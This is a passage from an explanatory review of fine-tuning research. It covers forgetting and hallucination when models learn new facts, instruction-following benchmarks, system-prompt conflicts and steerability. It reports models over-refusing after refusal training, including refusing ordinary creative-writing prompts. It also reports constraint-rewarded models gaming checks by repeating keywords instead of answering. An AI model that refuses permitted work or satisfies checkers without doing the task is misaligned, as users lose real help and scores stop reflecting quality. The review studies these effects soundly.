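With standard SFT, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent, when the model had learned the question format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline, so the new facts were responsible, rather than fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell further, from about 64 to 43 per cent, on facts that the base model recalled less reliably. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points less accurate than the versions trained only on known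 facts.

LoRA gave only modest protection against forgetting. Ghosh and colleagues had found that LoRA models made fewer factual errors than fully tuned ones, but in this experiment the LoRA models learned almost all the new facts and still forgot many old ones.

Self-distillation worked much better. The researchers first tuned the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained on all the facts with an extra term in the loss:

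L = L_SFT + λ · KL(saved copy ‖ model being trained)

The KL term penalizes the new model as its next-token predictions move away from those of the saved copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below the peak. Applying the penalty to just the 76 tokens to which the saved copy assigned the highest probability worked about as well, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The benefit seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy above Greece for Milan. A penalty on changes to the weights helped much less.

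Kaplan and colleagues then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had labels built from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the invented places had name-like labels, but by no more than 4 points when they had random identifiers.

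To test degrees of similarity, the researchers replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before tuning, they measured how closely the base model's internal representations of these names resembled those of real cities.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities before tuning (cosine) | Accuracy lost after learning 10,000 facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
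| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which each place has a key, k, and each country an output direction, u. Suppose the model learns that a new place is in country a. To a first approximation, the score of any country y for an old place then changes by

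η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of Greece also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. After enough such changes, Greece overtakes Italy. A random identifier has less overlap, so it disturbs Milan less. The formula is a simplification, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict only which new facts do more damage, not how much.

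The results are strong evidence against the idea that the model runs out of room, since it learned a million facts about random identifiers without forgetting much. They also count against a general habit of guessing as the cause of forgetting, because training on either kind of invented place taught the model to answer questions it had no basis for answering. It is harder to rule out that the model learned a narrower habit of guessing about anything that looks like a place name, including "Milan". The researchers also did not test whether either training set made the model guess more about real places it had never learned about.

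*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mechanism. As models learned new facts, their attention to the name in the question weakened and they relied more on the words around it. The problem spread to similarly worded questions. The total share of new facts mattered less than whether all the examples of one type of knowledge were new. Bringing back a small number of known facts late in training substantially reduced the harm.

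### Protecting known facts in ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their remedies on 15,000 of Alpaca's general instructions, where facts are mixed in with other content. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 82 per cent on a set of known facts before this training. During standard SFT, its accuracy rose to 86.9 per cent after three passes, then fell to 79.5 per cent after five. It ended at 85.2 per cent with self-distillation and 86.0 per cent when training updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

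Under standard SFT, the score fell 7.4 points from its peak but only 2.6 points from its starting value, which is about six of the test's 229 questions. Standard SFT had the highest score of any run after three passes, which suggests that stopping earlier would have avoided the drop, as it did for Gekhman and colleagues.

Self-distillation did not visibly reduce the quality of replies. A model judge preferred the self-distilled model's replies to the dataset's reference answers 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for the model trained with standard SFT and 38.8 per cent for the base model. The difference between the two tuned models is within the normal variation between runs.

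Training only the attention layers lowered the preference rate to 47.2 per cent. The model also learns almost no new facts this way, so the method suits developers who want to change a model's behaviour but not its knowledge. The evidence is inconsistent on which attention weights to train. In the published figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, training all of them together preserved known facts, but an appendix to the same paper states that this is insufficient and that developers must train only one part of the attention layers.

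### Cutting unfamiliar claims from long answers

A long answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. One response in LIMA, for example, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. Few base models will have learned that reference, but training on it teaches the model to include a citation in its answers.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, developed a method called UNIT that looks for such claims and cuts them. It splits each response into separate claims and estimates how certain the base model is of each. For every token in a claim, it compares the probability of alternatives with the same meaning to the probability of all alternatives that make the same kind of claim:

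certainty = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradictory meaning)]

If a response gives a city's population as 3 million, the base model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "3" or "three" and 0.5 to other numbers. UNIT ignores words that would begin some other kind of statement, so the certainty for that token is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. It multiplies the certainties for all the tokens in a claim, marks the least certain quarter of claims in the dataset as unfamiliar, and has another model rewrite the responses without those claims.

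Wu and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on LIMA and on LFRQA, a set of long answers in specialised fields. The tuned models then wrote 500 biographies and described 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark of real-world people, places and things. Another model checked each claim against sources. Cutting unfamiliar claims from the training responses raised the share of true claims in all 16 combinations of model and training data, on both tests. With the full LFRQA set, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50.2 to 70.5 per cent for Llama and from 49.6 to 54.4 per cent for Qwen.

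Unfamiliar claims harmed these models even though training made only three passes through the data. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, such claims did almost no harm until much later. The results probably differ because the two studies measure different effects. Forgetting sets in as the model memorises new facts, which takes many passes. A model can learn much sooner that a good biography includes dates, places and awards, and then supply them for people it knows little about.

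The shorter responses could also explain some of the gain, as Ghosh and colleagues' results with shortened LIMA answers suggest. To separate the effect of length from the effect of familiarity, researchers need to vary which claims they cut.

### The same prompts with known or unknown claims

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 3,468 opening prompts and responses from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They split each response into claims. For every claim that depended on knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the base model Qwen3-4B answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got an answer that agreed with it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. By this standard, about a fifth of the claims were unknown.

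The main comparison used the same prompts with three versions of the responses, in which 100, 50 or 0 per cent of the knowledge-dependent claims were known. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The researchers then asked the tuned models for 500 biographies.

| Known claims in training responses | Refusals, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported, answered prompts only | FActScore |
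|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

FActScore is the share of claims in a response that the evidence supports, averaged over all responses, but Becker and colleagues score a refusal as 100 per cent. If a model refuses four of ten prompts and half the claims in each of its six answers are supported, its FActScore is (4 × 100 + 6 × 50)/10 = 70 per cent. If it had answered all ten prompts equally well, it would have scored 50 per cent.

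Much of the first model's 31-point lead over the second therefore comes from refusals. Among answered prompts, the lead is 12 points. Even this may overstate the improvement, because the first model wrote only 286 biographies, compared with the second's 487, and may have refused the hardest subjects, which would raise its average. In a similar comparison, Becker and colleagues found that refusals fell almost entirely on subjects about which a normally tuned model made false claims.

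Still, length doesn't explain the results. The responses with only known claims were the longest, averaging 16.5 claims, compared with 12.6 for those with only unknown claims. The lack of a clear difference between 50 and 0 per cent known claims is harder to explain. Perhaps a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the facts, but a single run at each of three levels can't establish this.

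All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but one refused 214 times and another 4. This resembles the TriviaQA result of Kang and colleagues. When the model knows every claim left in the training answers, the refusals coincide with gaps in its knowledge. If the answers also contain claims it doesn't know, the training data includes examples of both refusing and answering without the knowledge, so the model has no consistent rule to learn.

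Becker and colleagues also compared several remedies on the full set of conversations. FLAME, an earlier method, replaces the training responses to factual questions with the base model's own answers, on the assumption that these stay within its knowledge. Recall Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues introduced, keeps the original responses but removes the unknown claims. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it substitutes a refusal.

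| Training responses | Refusals, out of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported, answered prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT, with uncertain claims cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME did not help, probably because a base model's own answers contain errors that the tuned model learns to imitate. The UNIT result is the clearest evidence that training on unfamiliar claims leads a model to make false ones, because the number of refusals barely changed. The model gave almost as many supported claims as before but about 2,900 fewer unsupported ones, going by these percentages. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims but gave only half as many supported claims.

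### What each remedy costs

Training a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer removes many wrong answers, but also some right ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At its peak, the model trained on this set answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers. Longer training reduced accuracy with the original answers, but with the replacements it did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered.

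A model that has learned to refuse may also refuse when it shouldn't. In one test by Becker and colleagues, half the questions contained invented concepts and should have been refused. Recall Rewrite raised the proportion of these the model refused from 50.7 to 79.1 per cent, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 67.7 to 62.6 per cent. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing that needed few facts. These refusals account for the whole drop in its score, from 57.5 to 54.3 per cent.

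Cutting claims from the training responses without adding many refusals makes a model's answers less detailed. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how informative each model's answers were compared with those of a LIMA-tuned model, ignoring whether they were true. A score of 50 means the two were equally informative. When UNIT cut the unfamiliar claims from the full LFRQA set, Llama's score on biographies fell from 15.6 to 10.0 and Qwen's from 47.5 to 39.7. The loss was less consistent for Qwen, whose answers became more informative in some settings.

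To keep the detail in the responses, Wu and colleagues left them intact and added a list of the claims that the base model was unsure of. The tuned models learned to write such lists, and their answers were about as informative and accurate as before. But the lists were little use as warnings. Averaged over true and false claims, the models sorted between 49 and 55 per cent correctly, where chance gives 50. Even with the best possible cut-off, the underlying measure of uncertainty rarely sorted more than 65 per cent correctly, so much of the problem lies in the measure, because a model can be sure of a false claim and unsure of a true one.

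Another approach is to train on questions that no model could answer. In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Temizel replaced some general instructions with questions about terms that don't exist. Across 400 LoRA runs on two already instruction-tuned models, this raised scores on a test with other invented terms by 1.4 to 26.5 per cent. FActScore rose by only about 0.5 per cent, and MMLU fell by about 0.3. Recognising an invented term is evidently a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know a fact about something real.

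Developers can also change the loss rather than the responses. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) added a penalty for high confidence in target tokens that state poorly supported facts. The penalty applies only if the target would remain the model's first choice afterwards, so that it reduces confidence without teaching a different answer. A stronger penalty reduced general ability more. The tests of factual questions gave the model retrieved passages, so they are weak evidence about recall from memory.

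### How the later stages of OLMo 3 compare

Becker and colleagues also measured how later training changed the same behaviour, using the published versions of OLMo 3 7B. After SFT, the model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7 per cent of the claims in its answers were supported. After DPO, it refused 200, and the share of supported claims rose to 45.7 per cent. After RLVR, it refused 229, and the share rose to 51.8 per cent. FActScore rose from 34.7 to 72.4 over the three stages, partly because of the refusals. But the later stages did more than make the model cautious, because the number of supported claims also rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, even though the final model wrote far fewer biographies.

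On WildHalu, the later stages made little difference. The share of supported claims was 77.9 per cent after SFT, 76.6 after DPO and 78.5 after RLVR. When Becker and colleagues tuned the OLMo 3 base model with Recall Rewrite alone, the share was 82.7 per cent on WildHalu and 47.3 on biographies, where the model refused to answer 120 times. Changing the facts in the SFT data can thus match or exceed the effect of later stages on some questions, though no one has tested whether DPO and RLVR would further improve a model trained with Recall Rewrite.

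## Following constraints, resolving conflicts and adapting to the user

OpenAI's claim that InstructGPT follows instructions much better than GPT-3 covers at least three abilities. The model has to meet explicit constraints, such as a user's request for a reply of under 50 words. It has to choose between conflicting instructions, such as when a company has told its assistant to answer only in English and a customer asks for French. It also has to adapt to examples, even if it would normally write differently, such as when a user pastes in three old emails and asks for a fourth in the same style. Most tests of these abilities use released models that have been through several training stages, so they can't isolate the effect of SFT.

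### Checking constraints by program

IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether models meet constraints that a program can check. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one to three constraints of 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. A short Python function checks each type, for instance by counting words. The strict score uses the reply as written. The loose score also accepts a reply that passes after the program removes its first or last line or some of its formatting, so an opening such as "Here is your letter" need not cause a failure.

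These functions don't check whether the model did the task. If a prompt asks for a letter of more than 400 words, a 401-word response on any subject will pass.

By 2025 many leading models scored over 80 per cent on IFEval, including one family with models as small as 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than a general skill, since developers often generate training data from the same list. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types absent from IFEval, such as requiring a response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

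They also tested the published versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Llama 3.1 8B. The last row of the table shows the preference-trained version after extra reinforcement learning on constraints. In AlpacaEval 2, another model judges replies to general requests.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
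| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| After preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Final, after RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| Preference-trained, then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

Both constraint scores rose at every published stage, but they stayed more than 50 points apart. Pyatkin and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign of overfitting to IFEval. But they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so part of the gap must come from the harder test.

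Their training experiments are better evidence that the skill is partly tied to particular constraints. In one, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with similar changes to the other types of constraint. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range. In another, they left whole categories out of the training data and found that only some constraints need specific practice. Leaving out constraints on length or keywords clearly lowered the IFEval score, but leaving out constraints on capital letters or format made almost no difference.

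The table can't show how much SFT added because it has no row for the base model. The researchers could not test models without a chat template. An and colleagues offer more direct evidence. When they left the instructions out of the training data, models met fewer detailed requirements.

### Rewarding a model for meeting constraints

For the extra reinforcement learning, Pyatkin and colleagues attached constraints to prompts from Tülu's SFT data and rewarded each reply according to how many it met. They used IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones. None of these 54 types appear in IFBench, so the 19-point gain on IFBench was on types not seen in this training. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked best, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

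A model can reach similar scores without any SFT. Pyatkin and colleagues applied the same kind of training directly to the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which then scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. This model wrote out its reasoning before answering and had a much higher length limit, which may explain why it beat the tuned model on IFBench. An assistant may still need SFT, since a Qwen2.5 base model trained in this way scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

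Training on constraints also made Tülu's general replies worse, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most, with a minimum length and several required keywords. The model did not answer the question and instead wrote the keywords in bold over and over.

To discourage such replies, the researchers added a reward model that scored general quality. A reply that met its constraints gained a point if its quality score was high and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, so most of the gain on unseen constraints disappeared.

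In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 29 new constraint types. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0 per cent, but its median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. Some replies contained only the required words. The model's score also fell from 39.2 to 37.4 on AdvancedIF, a test in which another model marks replies against experts' criteria.

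Goldstein and colleagues also built training data that reward the model for the content of each section as well as its form. With these data, the model was much less likely to drop the task, and its AdvancedIF score rose slightly, to 40.1. Its IFBench score barely changed, at 27.8. A large gain on IFBench can thus come with worse performance on the task itself, which a test that checks only the constraints will not detect.

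### Scores in 2026 and longer lists of instructions

Models score much higher on IFBench now than when it appeared. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, Grok 4.3 now scores highest at 83.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9. The scores don't closely follow general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026) reported 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9 for GPT-5.5, but between 54.3 and 58.6 for three Claude models. One of the three, Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index.

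Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says the pattern arises because training on coding or tool use rarely improves constraint following. If he is right, the scores partly reflect which developers chose to train for constraint following. IFBench's constraints have also been public since 2025, so some developers may have trained on similar ones, as happened with IFEval.

Users and developers often give several instructions at once, and a model that sometimes fails at each one will usually follow all of them less often than any one alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on single instructions. The model included required keywords 98 per cent of the time, followed rules on bullet points 88 per cent of the time and met sentence counts 73 per cent of the time. If these successes were independent, GPT-4o would meet all three requirements in about 63 per cent of replies (0.98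 × 0.88 × 0.73).

Models also follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows. In Distyl AI's *IFScale*, a model writes a business report that must include a list of keywords, and the score is the share of them that it uses. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the results for lists of 10 to 500 keywords. With 500 keywords, the best of the 20 models used 68 per cent. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o fell fastest at the start. Most errors were omissions, and at 150 to 200 keywords, models missed later keywords noticeably more often than earlier ones.

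Long lists can also contain instructions that are hard to satisfy together. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that this tension was an important reason why models followed instructions less well as the number rose to ten. It can't be the whole reason, because Kutomanov found a decline even with instructions that don't interact. In that test, GPT-4o mini had to replace words in a meaningless text, with a separate rule for each word. It could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95 per cent.

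In a conversation, a model may also lose track of earlier requests. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which requirements on the form of the answer accumulate over 20 turns. Across three models, the share of requirements met fell from 81 per cent at the first turn to 64 per cent at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share by about 22 points, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the requirements rather than in meeting them.

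Newer models follow constraints better when each one applies to a small part of the text. Goldstein and colleagues asked 17 models for documents with an outline and separate constraints for each section, such as writing it in German or using "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on average and 0.91 on long documents with the most constraints. GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 to 0.47 as constraints were added to short documents. When far fewer constraints applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.71. A model marked many of the constraints, and its marks matched those of human markers only moderately well, so small differences between models mean little.

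### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Developers who build applications on a model usually set rules for the assistant in a system prompt. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, says that these rules should normally override a user's conflicting instructions. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow this order of priority, using 100 ordinary tasks and six pairs of incompatible constraints. In one test, the system prompt required at least 10 sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. They also swapped the two constraints, so that a model could not do well just by preferring long answers.

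The table shows how often each model met the constraint that had priority. For the last column, Geng and colleagues labelled both constraints and stated in the user's message which one to follow.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict (%) | Conflict, priority given only by the system prompt (%) | Conflict, system prompt adds that the model must always comply (%) | Conflict, constraints labelled and ranked (%) |
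|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 75.1 |

The models could meet the constraints, and most could usually follow a ranking stated in the prompt. But they gave an instruction little extra weight just because it was in the system prompt. The two OpenAI models did best, probably because OpenAI had trained them to rank instructions by source. Geng and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on four kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two. The tuning helped with some kinds but not others.

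The models' default tendencies decided many of the conflicts. When the user's message contained two conflicting constraints and didn't say which took priority, all six models favoured lower-case text over capitals and more than 10 sentences over fewer than five. Their replies rarely mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o's did so 12 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5's 0.1 per cent.

An update shows that newer models differ much more. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of constraints, including pairs on language, tone and format. Every model met single constraints at least 94 per cent of the time, but when constraints conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 10 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was again the lowest.

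To separate the authority of the system prompt from other influences, the researchers also put both constraints in the user's message and calculated

system authority = share following the system prompt − share following the same constraint when both are in the user's message

The difference was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B and +0.20 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but −0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, moving a rule into the system prompt made Llama less likely to follow it. Among the three Gemma 4 models, the difference grew with model size.

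The negative result may come from splitting the instructions across two messages rather than from the system prompt. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models on tasks such as naming data fields, with up to five instructions that each asked for a different style. They kept the wording fixed and changed only where each instruction appeared. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72 to 95 per cent followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23 to 63 per cent when they were in separate messages.

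Laddha and colleagues compared placing a rule in the system prompt with placing it in a labelled user message at the start of the conversation. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the rule less often when it was in the system prompt, by 6 to 49 points. When a later instruction conflicted with the system prompt, all the Qwen models followed the later instruction in most cases. The gpt-oss models mostly followed the system prompt when they chose one of the two. OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system instructions, so general instruction tuning may not teach this priority unless the training data include it.

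Further training on conflicting instructions can help. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to raise GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of instruction priority from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found that 32 recent model configurations followed the system prompt in an average of 84.6 per cent of direct conflicts with the user. Their test covers restrictions on topics and tools as well as format, so the figure isn't comparable with those of Geng and colleagues, but it suggests that disobeying the system prompt is no longer typical.

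Conflicts between more than two levels of priority are harder for models to resolve. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction a numbered priority, with up to 12 levels, and told the models to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflicted. Leading models passed only about 40 per cent of the tasks. But to pass a task, a model had to get every applicable instruction right. The coding tasks have six of these on average, and a model that got each one right 86 per cent of the time would get all six right only about 40 per cent of the time (0.86⁶). The low pass rate is therefore compatible with fairly good judgement on each conflict.

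### Adapting to new examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples only show which task the model should do, as when a few solved problems help a base model answer another one. Others contain information the model could not have known, such as how a particular person answered earlier survey questions. In-context steerability is the ability to use this new information, even when it goes against the model's expectations.

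Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks that require a model to adapt to information in the prompt, including predicting one person's opinions and guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution of numbers. They compared base and released instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. To be fair to the instruct versions, they tried three prompt formats and used the best result. The instruct versions were significantly less accurate than the base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7, two of which involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer. On general tests of ability, the instruct versions were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2.

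Accuracy often fell only slightly, but the instruct models' probabilities got much worse. The table shows how well the models predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the published losses. The last column in each group gives the results for a different kind of tuning that the researchers developed.

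| Model | Accuracy (%): base | Accuracy: instruct | Accuracy: Spectrum Tuning | Probability of actual answer (%): base | Probability: instruct | Probability: Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 22 | 1.7 | 26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 18 | 1.3 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 21 | 17 | 24 |

The instruct version of Gemma chose the person's actual answer almost as often as the base version did. But when it was wrong, it put so much probability on its own choice that the actual answer got very little. This matters if someone wants a range of likely answers rather than a single guess. It also fits the finding that tuned models tend to be overconfident on multiple-choice tests.

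Spectrum Tuning is itself a form of SFT. Each training sequence contains a task description and many outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers, in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the ones before it. On new tasks from other sources, the tuned model gave the right answers more probability than the base model did in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and about the same in ten. SFT therefore doesn't have to reduce steerability, and its effect depends on which behavior the training examples reinforce.

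Sorensen and colleagues suggest several reasons why ordinary tuning causes harm. It may create expectations too strong for a few examples to overcome, or it may rely too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. They did not test these explanations, and their comparison of released models can't distinguish between them.

### Training on one side of a question

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested one possible cause directly. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they tuned one copy of a model to choose one side and another copy to choose the other. They reserved all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

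SFT soon led the models to choose the trained side on almost every test question when the prompt expressed no preference. A developer might want such a default, so the researchers also explicitly asked the models to answer according to each side. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both requests. The models were highly steerable at the start but became less so during training, and Llama's steerability was close to zero by the end. RLHF and DPO had similar effects on the models trained with them.

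A model might fail because it refuses to take the other side or because it can't tell which answer belongs to that side. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues showed the models the same questions and asked only which answer matched a given side. Their ability to do this declined at about the same rate as steerability. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right answer. Outright refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures.

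"Can't" may be too strong, though. A model passed the recognition test on a question only if it matched both sides correctly, so one that had learned to ignore the description and always pick the trained answer would score zero, even if it still had the information to tell the two answers apart. Steerability also declined when the models wrote their own answers, but it declined later. Some could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions.

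The repair also suggests that the models had not lost the underlying knowledge. Dierking and colleagues gave the final Llama models a little more SFT, this time on matching answers to both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on test questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the models may partly have relearned to respond to that wording. Even so, a developer can apparently give a model a strong default and still leave it able to depart from it.

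This experiment is good evidence that one-sided SFT can make a model less steerable, because the researchers changed only the training. But each run used multiple-choice questions about a single value, with the same side always correct. Ordinary instruction data are far more varied, so the near-total loss in Llama can't be used to estimate how much steerability a typical chat assistant loses.

### How a model can get better at constraints and worse at adapting

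A strong default can be harmless when the prompt states a clear requirement but still interfere when the model has to infer what the user wants. Suppose a user's earlier messages are ten times as likely to come from someone who prefers answer B as from someone who prefers answer A. If a model starts with a probability of 60 per cent for A, the messages should lower it to about 13 per cent. If it starts at 98 per cent, the same messages lower it only to about 83 per cent, so the model still chooses A. The model uses the evidence correctly in both cases, but tuning has made its initial preference harder to overcome.

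Later training can strengthen a default even when people only slightly prefer it. In the standard formula, RLHF multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(βΔ). Here Δ is the difference in their rewards, and β is larger when training puts less weight on staying close to the original model. If Δ is 0.5 and β is 6, even odds become about 20 to 1. Dierking and colleagues found that steerability fell further at higher values of β, in both RLHF and DPO.

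The two abilities also get different amounts of practice. In training data with constraints, the required length might be 50 words in one prompt and 400 in another, so the model can lower its loss or earn its reward only by using that information. In one-sided training, the correct answer is the same whatever values the prompt describes, so using them doesn't improve the model's loss or reward. Most assistants get some of both kinds of training, because their data varies the requested length and format but keeps a fairly uniform tone and outlook.

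The two successful remedies, Spectrum Tuning and the recognition questions, fit this explanation because both trained models on examples in which the right output depended on the person or viewpoint in the prompt. However, the evidence for the two abilities comes from different models and training data, so it can't show how often a gain in constraint following reduces steerability in the same model.

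## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared from the same starting model

If copying other people's responses limits generalisation, a model that learns from its own responses through reinforcement learning should perform better when the task changes. Most of the evidence for this comes from narrow reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check.

### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

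In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) first gave the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of compute.

In the card game, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Other tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

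| Change between training and test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text version | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, image version | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Type of direction, text version | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Type of direction, image version | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

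The card rows show the percentage of games solved, and the direction rows show the percentage of correct steps. The city row shows the score on a published navigation benchmark.

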